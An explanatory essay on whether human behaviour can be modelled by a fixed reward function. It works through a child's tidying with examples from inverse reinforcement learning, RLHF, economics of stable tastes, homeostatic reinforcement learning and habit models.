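# Whether human behaviour fits a fixed reward function

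## What it means for behaviour to fit a fixed reward

A child puts her toys back in their box, her father praises her, and the next evening she puts them back again. Economists and computer scientists have a standard explanation for such repetition, which supposes that the child assigns a number to each thing she might do in a given situation and acts to make the total as large as she can. The rule that assigns the numbers is her reward function. If the rule stays the same from one month to the next, her reward is fixed, even if her behaviour changes. This matters because engineers now build AI systems that work out what people want by watching what they do or by asking them to choose, and most of those engineers assume the reward is fixed.

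Suppose a father praises his daughter for tidying away her toys, and she tidies again the next evening. This is weak evidence that her behaviour fits a fixed reward. She may tidy because praise is worth the effort to her. She may instead have formed a habit, so that seeing toys on the floor prompts her to tidy without weighing anything. Or the praise may have changed her, so that she now likes a tidy room and would tidy without being praised. Her behaviour on the second evening fits all three explanations. For the first to be true, tidying must have a value to her that is not defined merely by the fact that she does it, she must tidy more often because that value is higher than the value of leaving the toys, and both values must stay the same when her father stops praising her. The last condition is the easiest for an observer to test.

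### States, actions and returns

The usual framework is the Markov decision process. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the versions used in economics and computer science, defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function r(s, a), a rule for the probability of each next state, and a discount factor. A state describes the situation, for example that it is evening, the toys are on the floor, and the child's father is in the room. The actions are to tidy the toys or to leave them. A policy is the child's rule for picking an action in each state, and it can be probabilistic, such as tidying on nine evenings in ten. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so a modeller who thinks something from the past still matters has to include it in the state.

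The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the simpler example of a thermostat that learns by trial and error. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Later the heater comes on when the room is cold and goes off when it is warm. The policy has changed while the reward function has stayed the same, so a change in a person's behaviour does not prove a change in what she finds rewarding.

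The quantity to maximise is the discounted return,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 per day. Praise worth 3 to the child counts for 3 if it comes tonight, 2.7 if it comes tomorrow, and about 1.4 if her father saves it for a week. Where the future is uncertain, the child maximises the expected return, and Q(s, a) is the usual symbol for what she can expect in total if she takes action a in state s and chooses well from then on.

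### From behaviour back to reward

In reinforcement learning, an engineer starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning, as Ng and Russell (2000) posed it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, extracts a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They wanted to use it to pass an expert's skill to a machine and to find out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. But they found that many reward functions fit the same policy. For instance, if every action earns zero reward, every policy is optimal.

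People are not optimal, so an observer needs some rule for how often they fall short. The common choice is the Boltzmann rule, also known as softmax or logit:

P(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, b)), summing over every available action b

The person takes better actions more often, and the number β sets how strongly she favours them. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always taking the best action. When β is above 0, the more reward a mistake would lose, the less often she makes it. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives every simulated person a choice rule of this form.

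Preference learning starts from comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which was better. They then fitted a reward function so that the chance of someone preferring clip 1 to clip 2 came out as

P(1 over 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

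with R₁ and R₂ standing for the fitted reward added up over each clip. This is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, and chess players know a relative of it in the Elo rating, where the gap between two players' points gives the odds of one beating the other. It is also the Boltzmann rule with two options and a β of 1. Christiano and colleagues added a patch to it. People slip at some constant rate even when one clip is far better, which the formula cannot reproduce, so they assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random. Between half an hour and five hours of a person's time was enough for most of the tasks they tried. Developers later applied the same approach to language models, under the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

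The two methods are more similar than they look. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) point out in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that a demonstration is also a choice among all the things the person could have done, and so is pushing a robot away or turning it off. An observer can treat each of these choices as evidence about a reward function.

### The tidying child in numbers

Suppose that, for the child, the effort of tidying is worth −1, praise is worth 3, and leaving the toys out is worth 0, and that β is 1. The toys will be out again tomorrow whatever she does tonight, so future rewards are the same for both choices and don't affect the comparison.

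| Period | Value of tidying | Value of leaving | Evenings on which she tidies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any praise | −1 | 0 | 27% |
| Praise is certain | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0 | 88% |
| Praise has stopped and she has learnt this | −1 | 0 | 27% |

The first figure is e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + 1), or 0.37 divided by 1.37. The second is e² / (e² + 1), or 7.39 divided by 8.39.

The important prediction is that the child returns to tidying on 27% of evenings once the praise stops. The exact percentages matter little because they follow from numbers picked for convenience. With β at 3, she would tidy on 5% of evenings without praise and on nearly all of them with it. But the first and last rows match regardless of how much she dislikes tidying, how much she values praise, or the value of β. After the praise stops, she faces the same choice as at the start, with the same values, so under a fixed reward of this simple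 kind, she has no reason to choose differently.

The child needs time to find out that the praise has stopped. While she still thinks praise is as likely as not, she expects 3 × ½ − 1 = 0.5 from tidying and does it 62% of the time. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the pitfalls of inverse reinforcement learning, stress that actions depend on beliefs as well as preferences and that an observer sees neither directly. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, model one version of this, in which a person chooses by the Boltzmann rule on her current estimate of the reward, and the estimate approaches a fixed true reward. So to judge whether the child's reward is fixed, we should look at the level where her tidying settles, since a slow decline after the last praise is no evidence against it.

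An observer can also work backwards from choices to values. Under the Boltzmann rule with β at 1, the logarithm of the odds of tidying equals the difference in value between tidying and leaving. Odds of 27 to 73 give −1 and odds of 88 to 12 give 2, so praise is worth 3. Rawat and Rust show that choices reveal only differences in value, so a child for whom tidying is worth 9 and leaving 10 is indistinguishable from this one. The observer also can't determine the scale of the values without knowing β, because if β were 2, values half as large would produce the same behaviour.

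The 12% of evenings on which she passes up the praise can be interpreted in different ways. Computer scientists often treat them as mistakes. Economists tend to assume that she picked the best option every time, and that on those evenings something the observer could not see, such as a headache or a good book, made a different option best. Rawat and Rust derive the same formula from this second assumption, provided the unseen influences follow a suitable bell-like distribution. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a third derivation, in which a person has limited energy for working out which action is best. All three interpretations give the same percentages, but they imply quite different things about the child's competence.

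### Three things that go by the name of reward

So far, "reward" has meant the number that the child maximises. This number is part of the model, and nobody observes it. In the example, it is 2 on an evening when she tidies and hears praise, with her effort already subtracted.

Psychologists more often speak of a reinforcer, which is any consequence that makes the preceding action more frequent. If the child tidied on 27% of evenings before the praise began and on 88% after, praise is a reinforcer for her tidying. She could be tidying more often because she weighs the pros and cons or because praise has made it a routine, so evidence that praise "works" doesn't show whether she is maximising anything.

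Neuroscientists use the word "reward" for activity in the brain, especially in the dopamine cells of the midbrain. These cells fire in a burst when an outcome is better than the animal expected and fall quiet when it is worse, so the signal tracks surprise about reward more closely than reward itself. Many learning algorithms contain a similar quantity. The program compares the reward it received with its estimate and shifts the estimate by some fraction of the gap. On the first evening of praise, the child expected −1 and got 2, a gap of +3. A month later she expects 2 and gets 2, so the gap is zero. On the first evening without praise, the gap is −3. A researcher who read the fading brain signal as a fading reward would wrongly conclude that the child had stopped caring about praise, when its reward to her is still 2.

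### One function from many occasions

A single choice reveals very little about a person's reward function, so both learning methods pool many choices. Christiano and colleagues kept every comparison in one database and fitted one reward function to everything collected so far. The program's estimate changed as answers came in, and they picked training algorithms that could cope with this, but they treated answers from the first hour and the last as evidence about the same reward function. In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer multiplies the probabilities of all the recorded actions, each computed from the same candidate reward, and looks for the candidate that makes the record most probable.

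Economists have done this for decades with dynamic discrete choice models, which they use to predict how people would respond to, say, a new tax on cars. In the notation of Rawat and Rust, the economist chooses the parameters θ that maximise

L(θ) = Πᵢ Πₜ P(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ; θ)

where the product runs over every person i and every period t. There is one θ for all of them. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of works on the same principle at another scale: researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips on Google Maps, and improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

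Pooling does no harm if the recorded state includes everything that changes an action's value. Suppose an observer watches the child for a month without praise and a month with it, and writes down only whether the toys were on the floor. He sees her tidy on about 57% of evenings and concludes that tidying is worth 0.3 more to her than leaving the toys, when the difference was actually −1 without praise and 2 with it. If he had also recorded whether praise was on offer, he would have recovered both values, and one reward function would have covered both months.

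Researchers usually assume without argument that there is a single reward function to infer. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) states the premise of RLHF as being that people have a hidden reward function that produces their preferences, or at least that it is reasonable to model them this way. Standard practice also holds β constant, which treats people as equally careful on every question. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, say that existing alignment techniques model human preferences with one static reward function, and call this unrealistic. Some methods do let the reward change. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let the inferred reward drift slowly over time, and the method in *Efficient Reward Identification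 In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) can favour time-varying rewards that rarely switch over others that also fit.

### How much the number may depend on

Whether one reward function can fit all of a person's recorded behaviour depends on what the function takes as input. In the strictest version, an outcome-only reward, the only input is the outcome. In chess, for example, a win is always worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Similarly, if praise were worth 3 to a child, it would be worth 3 whether she was rested or exhausted, and whether it was the first time that week or the fortieth.

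A state-dependent reward also depends on the person's present condition. Praise might be worth 3 to the child when she is rested and 1 when she is tired, in which case the same reward function has her tidying for praise on 88% of her rested evenings and half of her tired ones. Whether a change in condition counts as a change in reward depends partly on what is included in the state. Ashwood and colleagues studied mice that ran freely through a maze for seven hours, some of them short of water, and they list thirst, satiety and fatigue among the reasons why an animal's reward may vary over time. Carroll and colleagues think it debatable whether a man's reward function has changed if he turns down breakfast because he has just eaten breakfast. If the state includes hunger or thirst, one unchanging function can describe both the mouse and the man. A state-dependent reward still predicts the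 child's return to 27%, provided that she is in the same condition at the end as at the beginning.

A history-dependent reward takes everything that has happened so far as input. Suppose the child ends up tidying on 15% of evenings after the praise stops, well below where she began. Psychologists call this kind of fall the overjustification effect. A modeller can accommodate it by having tidying subtract 1 from the reward of a child who has never been praised for it, and 1.7 from the reward of a child who was praised for a month before the praise stopped. The rule is still fixed, because the month of praise is one of its inputs. Carroll and colleagues proved that once someone has settled how to score a whole history, any problem with changing rewards can be turned into one with a static reward, if necessary by writing the entire history into the state.

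If the reward can depend on history, the claim no longer rules behaviour out, and it comes close to the general result that any behaviour fits some reward function. For example, if a child settles at 15%, that is not evidence against a history-dependent reward. The same behaviour refutes an outcome-only reward, and it counts against a state-dependent reward unless someone can identify and measure the condition that changed.

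## The view that the reward is fixed and only knowledge, bodily state and errors vary

If the child's reward is fixed, something else must have changed when she settles at a new rate of tidying. She may have got quicker at it, discovered that it pleases her father, or been more tired than usual. She may also be making a mistake, such as putting off a job she means to do. Economists, neuroscientists and computer scientists have worked out each of these possibilities in detail. When they are included, a fixed reward can explain far more behaviour than it could in the simple calculations about praise and effort, where the child always goes back to 27%.

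### Tastes that stay the same while skill grows

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed to treat tastes like the Rocky Mountains, which nobody argues about because they will be there next year and are the same for everyone. This differs from the usual reading of the proverb that there is no disputing about tastes, which people take as advice to stop arguing once a disagreement comes down to taste. Stigler and Becker had a practical reason for assuming constant tastes. The assumption requires economists to keep looking for a change in prices or incomes when behaviour changes, instead of attributing it to a change in taste and having nothing left to investigate.

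Their main example is music. The economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become, and he put this down to a change in the man. In Stigler and Becker's account, what the listener values is the appreciation of music, which he produces himself out of time and a stock of skill that they call music capital:

U = U(M, Z), with M = M(t, S)

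Here M is the amount of appreciation, Z is everything else he enjoys, t is the time he spends on music, and S is his music capital. Past appreciation adds to S, and a larger S makes each further hour produce more appreciation, while the function U stays the same.

In the simplest case, M = t × S. If an hour of the man's time is worth £12, a unit of appreciation costs him £12 as a beginner, when S is 1, and £4 once S has reached 3. He then consumes more of it for the same reason that he would buy more apples if their price fell. Stigler and Becker also count the skill that today's listening builds for later, which lowers the price of listening further for the young, because they have longer to use that skill.

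The man may get more appreciation from music while spending less time on it, depending on how strongly he responds to the lower price. If a 1% fall in the price of appreciation makes him want ε% more, then in the simple case M is proportional to S^ε, and his hours, M divided by S, are proportional to S^(ε−1). If S triples and ε is 2, he gets nine times the appreciation and listens for three times as long. If ε is 0.5, he gets 73% more appreciation in 42% fewer hours. So the more he responds to price, the more likely his hours are to grow, a result that Stigler and Becker expected to surprise many readers.

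Heroin has the opposite effect, because each dose reduces the user's capacity for euphoria. If that capacity halves and ε is 0.5, the user takes 41% more heroin and gets 29% less euphoria from it. Stigler and Becker concluded that a tax on harmfully addictive goods should reduce addicts' use only a little, and that a tax on something like music should reduce use a lot. Saying only that the addict's tastes have changed gives no reason to predict either result.

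They explained habit in a similar spirit. Comparing prices takes effort, so a sensible shopper does it occasionally and in between goes back to the same shop. If a search costs C, the good costs p, and the price at a given shop creeps up by a fraction δ with each purchase, then the best number of purchases between searches is about

r = √(2C / δp)

If a search costs 5 and the price starts at 10 and creeps up 1% with each purchase, the shopper should buy from the same place ten times before searching again. To an onlooker, this would look like a habit that involved no calculation.

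The same reasoning applies to tidying. Suppose a month of practice makes the child so quick that the effort subtracts 0.2 from her reward instead of 1. When the praise stops, tidying has a net reward of −0.2 and she does it on 45% of evenings, well above the initial 27%. She dislikes effort as much as before, but tidying now takes less of it, which could be checked by timing her. Because practice raises her rate, it doesn't explain why a child might end up tidying less than she did at the start.

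### An inborn reward for approval

Stigler and Becker also applied their method to fashion. They suggested that people get social distinction from fashionable clothes, and that the wish for distinction stays constant while styles change. They did not ask where this wish comes from. One 2025 hypothesis, called Approval Reward, is that people are born with it.

This hypothesis says that the brain has an inborn reward function that makes pain bad, makes food good when one is hungry, and has dozens of other entries. One of them concerns what other people feel about us. A child gets a positive reward when somebody she likes or admires seems pleased with her, and a negative one when that person seems displeased. The size of the reward depends on how much the person matters to her, which would explain why 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore the fashions of 40-year-olds. All this is speculative,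 and nobody has yet found the hypothetical cells in the hypothalamus that would have to produce these rewards.

The hypothesis depends on distinguishing an inborn reward function from learned desires. The reward function is the rule that scores what happens to a person, and she learns her desires from those scores. A teenager whose friends admire baggy jeans learns to want them, and if her friends move on to skinny jeans, she will probably want those instead. Her tastes have changed in the everyday sense, but the rule that rewards her for her friends' approval has not.

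The child could acquire a desire to tidy by adjusting her estimate after each surprise. Rawat and Rust give the general version of this rule, Q-learning. Without its term for future rewards, which are the same whether or not she tidies, it is:

new Q = old Q + α × (r − old Q)

Q is her current estimate of what tidying is worth, r is the reward she has just had, and α, the learning rate, is the fraction of the gap that she closes. On the first evening of praise she expects −1, and her inborn reward is 2. With α at 0.5,

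new Q = −1 + 0.5 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.5

Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, her chance of tidying the next evening rises from 27% to 62%. After two more such evenings, Q is 1.625 and her chance is 84%, approaching 88%. She now wants to tidy and did not before, although the reward has been −1 for effort and 3 for approval throughout.

So far the child would still drift back to tidying on 27% of evenings if her father lost interest. But the hypothesis also includes the claim that people get some reward from imagining approval, though less than from receiving it. If picturing her father's pleasure is worth 0.8 to the child, then tidying with nobody there is worth −0.2, and she will do it on 45% of evenings. An adult would call the feeling pride. An observer might well conclude that she had come to like a tidy room for its own sake. He could test this by seeing whether she tidies less when she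 stops caring what her father thinks, for instance after a quarrel.

Approval is unlikely to be the only social reward in the function. People punish each other for harmless breaches of fashion, and a wish for approval can explain this only where punishing is already a recognised way to show one's values. The first person in a group to punish someone would have had no reason to expect approval, so some other motive must have started the practice, perhaps anger at people who get in one's way.

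The approval entry may also be stronger in some people than in others, and on one account it is very weak in sociopaths. Each person could still have a fixed reward, but such differences conflict with Stigler and Becker's view that tastes are much the same in everyone.

### Thirst, hunger and the set point

A thirsty animal seeks water and an hour later refuses it. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, showed how a single reward function can produce both. They assume that the body has a set point for each quantity it regulates, such as temperature or glucose. The animal's drive is its overall distance from those set points,

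D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

where hᵢ is the present level of quantity i and hᵢ* is its set point, while m and n are numbers that shape the curve. The reward from an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

The following example uses one quantity with a set point of 10, m and n both equal to 1, and a drink that adds 3 units.

| Level before | Distance before | Level after | Distance after | Reward |
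|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | +3 |
| 8.5 | 1.5 | 11.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 12 | 2 | −1 |

A drink can go from good to bad as a person's bodily state changes, while the reward function stays the same. An advantage of this state-dependent account is that physiologists can measure the state.

The simplest version has a flaw: the drink is worth 3 at both level 4 and level 2, even though the animal is much thirstier at level 2. Keramati and Gutkin therefore make n larger than m, and both larger than 1. With n at 4 and m at 2, the drink is worth 27 at level 4 and 39 at level 2. This change also means that one need reduces the value of meeting another. If the animal at level 4 is also 6 units short of food, the same drink is worth only about 14, because hunger keeps the overall drive high whether the animal drinks or not.

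They also proved that, if an animal discounts the future, the behaviour that earns it the most reward also keeps its body closest to the set points over time. This fails without discounting. An animal that strayed from 6 units from its set points to 20 and then came back to 0 would collect −14 and then +20. The total is 6, the same as for going straight to 0, even though the detour might have killed it. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the detour earns 4 and the direct route still earns 6.

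Keramati and Gutkin compared a simulation with an older experiment in which animals received daily injections of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, each after a distinctive cue. The animals' temperature fell sharply on the first day, but the fall gradually disappeared over eight days because they learnt to warm themselves in advance. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. The simulated animals could respond to the cue by warming up or doing nothing, and they too learnt to warm up and then overshot when the ethanol did not come. A fixed reward can therefore account for behaviour that changes over a week, and even for behaviour that harms the animal when its expectation is wrong. The comparison does not rule out other explanations, and Keramati and Gutkin chose the simulation's settings themselves.

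*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* later applied the theory to salt appetite and the dopamine response that goes with it, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applied it to eating over long periods. These are all bodily needs. Nobody can measure a child's level of praise or knows its set point, so we can't confirm that a child who shrugs off her father's tenth compliment of the day does so because she has had enough praise.

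### Mistakes that follow a pattern

The Boltzmann rule allows only for random mistakes, but many human mistakes are systematic. For example, a smoker may want to quit but still smoke every day. An observer who assumes her errors are random will conclude that she prefers smoking to quitting. Evans and colleagues tried to handle such cases by inferring a person's values and mistakes together.

Two kinds of error can change a person's behaviour while her reward function stays fixed. She may hold a false belief, such as thinking that a closed restaurant is open. She may also discount the future hyperbolically, which means dividing the value of something d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures her impatience. If k is 1, she prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to her now. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because they are worth $3.44 and $3.23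 to her now. After 30 days she will switch to the $100, even though neither her k nor her valuation of money has changed.

A person may or may not foresee a temptation. Evans and colleagues imagine a town with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice sets off for the café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and gives in when she gets close. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it. In the model, a restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a little later, so doughnuts can be more tempting when the shop is near, even if the café is better overall.

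The program works backwards from the route. It considers a large grid of possible people, each with her own preferences, beliefs, impatience, foresight and level of random error. For each one it calculates how likely she would be to take the observed route, and it raises or lowers that candidate's probability accordingly:

P(θ | route) ∝ P(route | θ) × P(θ)

where θ stands for the whole bundle. From Alice's route the program concludes that she either acts very randomly or failed to foresee the temptation. In the second case the café must be worth more to her than doughnuts, or she would not have headed for it, but not so much more that she could have walked past the shop. Beth's route is more ambiguous if there is also a noodle shop on it that has closed, since she may have been going there without knowing.

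Evans and colleagues then showed people the same routes. When 120 participants knew that the walker had accurate information and usually favoured the café, they gave their highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Other participants, 31 for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's, wrote their own explanations without this background. They cited false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the program also ranked these three explanations highest.

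In a last experiment, 50 people saw a walker choose doughnuts twice and the café once. The program gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, and 54% of the participants thought she did, with a margin of error of 7 points. A version of the program without impatience inferred that she preferred doughnuts. The agreement between the program and the participants is weaker evidence than it looks, because a probability and a share of people are different quantities, and the margin of error includes an even split. The walker was also fictional, so the experiment tested whether the program's inferences match people's, not whether people are right about each other.

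The child may also be impatient. Suppose her father praises her at bedtime, three hours after she tidies, and her k is 1 per hour. When it is time to tidy, the praise is worth 3/4 to her and the effort −1, so tidying has a total value of −0.25 and she does it on 44% of evenings. Ten hours earlier, the praise is worth 3/14 and the effort −1/11, for a total of +0.12, so in the morning she intends to tidy. An observer who ignored her impatience would conclude from her evenings that she values the praise less than she dislikes the effort.

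Defenders of a fixed reward disagree about whether discounting future rewards is a mistake. Evans and colleagues treat hyperbolic discounting as a bias to correct for when inferring what someone values. Stigler and Becker doubted that a preference for the present had ever explained any important behaviour, and thought that stable tastes would imply no discounting at all. Keramati and Gutkin argue that discounting makes the pursuit of reward good for the body. They would therefore infer different reward functions from the same choices, depending on how much of a person's impatience they attribute to values and how much to planning.

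### People who are still learning

Someone who has just moved to a new city does not yet know which café she likes. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods would treat her choices in the first week like those in the fiftieth, because they assume that her policy stays the same while the observer watches. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) drops that assumption and models the person as a learner with a fixed reward. The simulated learner starts by valuing every action at zero, updates its estimates after each attempt with a rule like the one for the tidying child, and chooses by applying the Boltzmann rule to its current estimates.

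A learner can reveal more about her preferences than an expert. Suppose a machine has two buttons, A and B, each of which gives an apple half the time and a banana half the time. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so her choices don't show which fruit she likes. A beginner's choices can, because she responds to the fruit she gets. If she presses A, gets an apple and presses A again, an observer can infer that she likes apples. If she switches to B, she probably doesn't.

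In simulations on a five-by-five grid with 25 possible reward functions, Giles and Chan found that learners could reveal more about their reward function than experts when choices were fairly random (β at 2), and less when choices were precise (β at 10). The observer had to know that he was watching a learner, since otherwise his inferences were hardly better than guessing. He did not need to know exactly how she learnt, because even with a somewhat wrong learning rule he gave the true reward function a probability of 20% or more in many cases, against 4% by chance. Giles and Chan left open whether real people learn in the way they assumed.

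Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked what an observer can be certain of recovering. They considered two kinds of learner and obtained very different answers.

The first is a no-regret learner. Her regret after T choices is the reward she would have collected by taking the best action every time, minus what she actually collected:

Regret = T × R(best action) − Σₜ R(aₜ)

The only requirement is that the learner's regret per choice shrinks towards zero as T grows. The observer can simply predict that her last choice is the one she likes best. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total reward lost by following these predictions exceeds the learner's own regret by at most 1. In an environment with several states, it exceeds her regret by at most the number of states.

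But the observer cannot learn how much she likes anything else. If she always picks the first action, her regret is zero whether only that action has any value or all the actions are equally good. No method can tell these two cases apart, so in the worst case the error in the estimated rewards never shrinks. For example, a child who tidies every evening might love praise or might not care either way.

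The second kind is the Boltzmann learner from earlier, who sometimes picks worse actions. How often she picks them shows how much worse they are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if the observer counts how often she takes each action, takes logarithms and divides by β, the results get ever closer on average to her true rewards, up to a constant that her choices never reveal.

The child's early, ignorant evenings matter less as the number of evenings grows. Suppose she tidies on half of the first 20 evenings, while she is finding out about the praise, and on 88% after that. After 100 evenings she has tidied on about 80% of them, and the logarithm of the odds is 1.4. After 1,000 evenings it is 1.9, close to the true difference of 2.

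The proof requires that the observer knows β, that the person has tried every action at least once and, most importantly, that her estimates converge on a true reward that never changes. Some other guarantees for this learner remain conjectures. Because the theorem assumes a fixed reward, it cannot be evidence that the reward is fixed. It shows that if the reward is fixed, an observer may still be able to find it despite a long initial period of poor choices.

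### Route preferences from 110 million trips

The best practical argument for the fixed-reward view may be that engineers have built something useful on it. The largest published application, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), aims to recommend the routes that travellers prefer, which are often not the fastest. It represents the world's roads as a network of about 200 million states and assigns every stretch of road a reward that depends on things like travel time, distance, surface and road type. It fits these rewards to the routes that people took.

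The researchers compared the result with a hand-tuned system that minimised travel time plus penalties for things such as U-turns and unpaved roads. A recommended route counted as correct only if it matched the traveller's route exactly. The gain of 16 to 24% in route quality is the relative rise in exact matches, 16% for driving and 24% for mopeds and scooters. For driving worldwide, the share of exact matches rose from about 43% to 50%, compared with 39% for always choosing the fastest route. In the nine metropolitan areas where the researchers tested two-wheelers, it rose from about 45% to 56%.

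In the most accurate version, a traveller weighs up all the alternatives for the next ten steps of the journey and assumes the single best path after that. The researchers suggest that people may plan this way, though the gain over other inverse reinforcement learning methods was under half a percentage point.

This is a success for the method, but it is only a weak test of whether people's rewards stay constant. All the trips came from a two-week period, which the researchers split by date into one part for fitting and another for testing. So they showed that preferences inferred on some days predict routes a few days later, but a preference such as a dislike of unpaved roads is unlikely to disappear that quickly. The trips also came from people who had the app's navigation switched on, so some people were probably just following its suggestions.

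The fitted rewards also reflect more than preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly listed a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the program compensated for the error by giving that stretch a large bonus. The researchers expect that some of the learned rewards do not reflect what users want. They also fitted a separate model to each region, and a model from one region did worse in another. This is some evidence against Stigler and Becker's idea that tastes hardly differ between people, although local road conditions missing from the data could produce the same pattern.

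### The price of so many explanations

A writer in Mises Daily, published by a free-market economics institute, argued against Stigler and Becker that a man who liked chocolate ice cream last year and vanilla this year has changed his tastes in any ordinary sense. The writer said that by calling this a change in "consumption capital", Stigler and Becker had ruled out changes in taste by definition and were left with constant tastes that nobody can ever observe.

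Stigler and Becker acknowledged that their thesis could not be proved directly. They called it "trivial" because it only requires economists to apply their usual logic as widely as possible. They also thought it demanding, because economists who accept it cannot give up on a hard problem by attributing it to tastes. They asked readers to judge the thesis by its predictions, such as the one about taxes on heroin.

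Most of the mechanisms in this view yield predictions when considered one at a time. A researcher can time the child's tidying, measure an animal's temperature, correct a walker's false belief about the noodle shop, or move the praise from bedtime to the moment when the last toy goes in the box. The view becomes hard to test when a modeller can choose among all the mechanisms after the fact. If the child settles at 45%, practice or imagined approval would explain it, and if she settles at 15%, perhaps she is more tired this month. Each added mechanism makes the view harder to refute, and critics say that with enough of them nothing could refute it. The view can be refuted only if the researcher names the mechanism and measures it before knowing where the child's tidying will settle.

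## The view that praise strengthens habits and nothing is being maximised

Her father's praise may simply have made tidying a habit for the child. If so, she is not pursuing praise or maximising anything else, and there is no reward function to find. An observer could still assign reward values that fit her choices, but they would describe her habits and might mislead him about what she wants.

### The law of effect

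More than a century ago, the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed the law of effect, the idea that people and animals tend to repeat actions that have led to rewarding outcomes. B. F. Skinner later studied it with animals in boxes, where pressing a lever or pecking a button produced food. The food strengthened the connection between seeing the lever and pressing it, until the sight of the lever was enough to make the animal press. The animal need not be seeking the food when it does so.

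In a simple version of this view, each time the child tidies and her father praises her, her chance of tidying the next evening moves a tenth of the way to 100%. It goes from 27% to 34%, then to 41% and 47%. Under the hypothesis of an inborn reward for approval, she also learnt gradually from praise, but she did so by estimating what tidying was worth and comparing it with leaving the toys. Here, praise only strengthens her tendency to tidy.

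Some researchers hold an intermediate view, the "model-free" account of habit. As *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes it, past rewards and punishments leave a person with a stored estimate of an action's long-run value in a given setting. She acts on that estimate without considering her current needs or what the action will cause. This is still a kind of maximising, though the estimate may be out of date.

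### Repetition without reward

Thorndike also had a less famous law of exercise. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (2025) describes it as a tendency to repeat previous actions regardless of reward. *Habits without values* (2019), by Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, turned this kind of idea into a computational model. For the child, its rule for updating a habit is

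new H = old H + α × (a − old H)

where H is the strength of her habit of tidying, a is 1 if she tidied this evening and 0 if she did not, and α is the speed of learning. With H at 0.27 and α at 0.1, one evening of tidying raises H to 0.343 and one evening of leaving the toys lowers it to 0.243. Praise does not appear in the formula.

A child with only this habit would learn nothing from her father. If her chance of tidying equals H, the expected change in H is always zero. H changes at random until she either always tidies or never does. If H starts at 0.27, she has a 27% chance of ending up always tidying, whether or not her father praises her.

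Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig therefore combined the habit with a goal-directed system that does respond to reward. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues explain in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making* that the habit builds on all past actions, including those the person chose for their results, so she can begin an action for a reason and continue it out of habit. In one of their simulations, action A earned a reward half the time and action B never did, until their reward rates swapped after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed system soon favoured B, but the habit kept favouring A until B had become the more frequent choice.

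The same thing can happen to the child. Suppose her chance of tidying is the average of her habit strength H and the rate at which she would tidy if she relied only on planning, which is 88% with praise and 27% without. After 60 evenings of praise, H is about 0.85. Her father then stops praising her, and she knows he has stopped.

| Evenings since the praise stopped | Habit strength H | Chance of tidying |
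|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 56% |
| 14 | 0.55 | 41% |
| 30 | 0.39 | 33% |
| 60 | 0.30 | 28% |

On the first of these evenings, an observer using the Boltzmann rule would conclude that tidying is worth about 0.24 more to her than leaving the toys, when it is actually worth 1 less. Her chance of tidying eventually returns to 27%, because planning gradually weakens the habit. In the full model, planning also counts for less as the habit strengthens.

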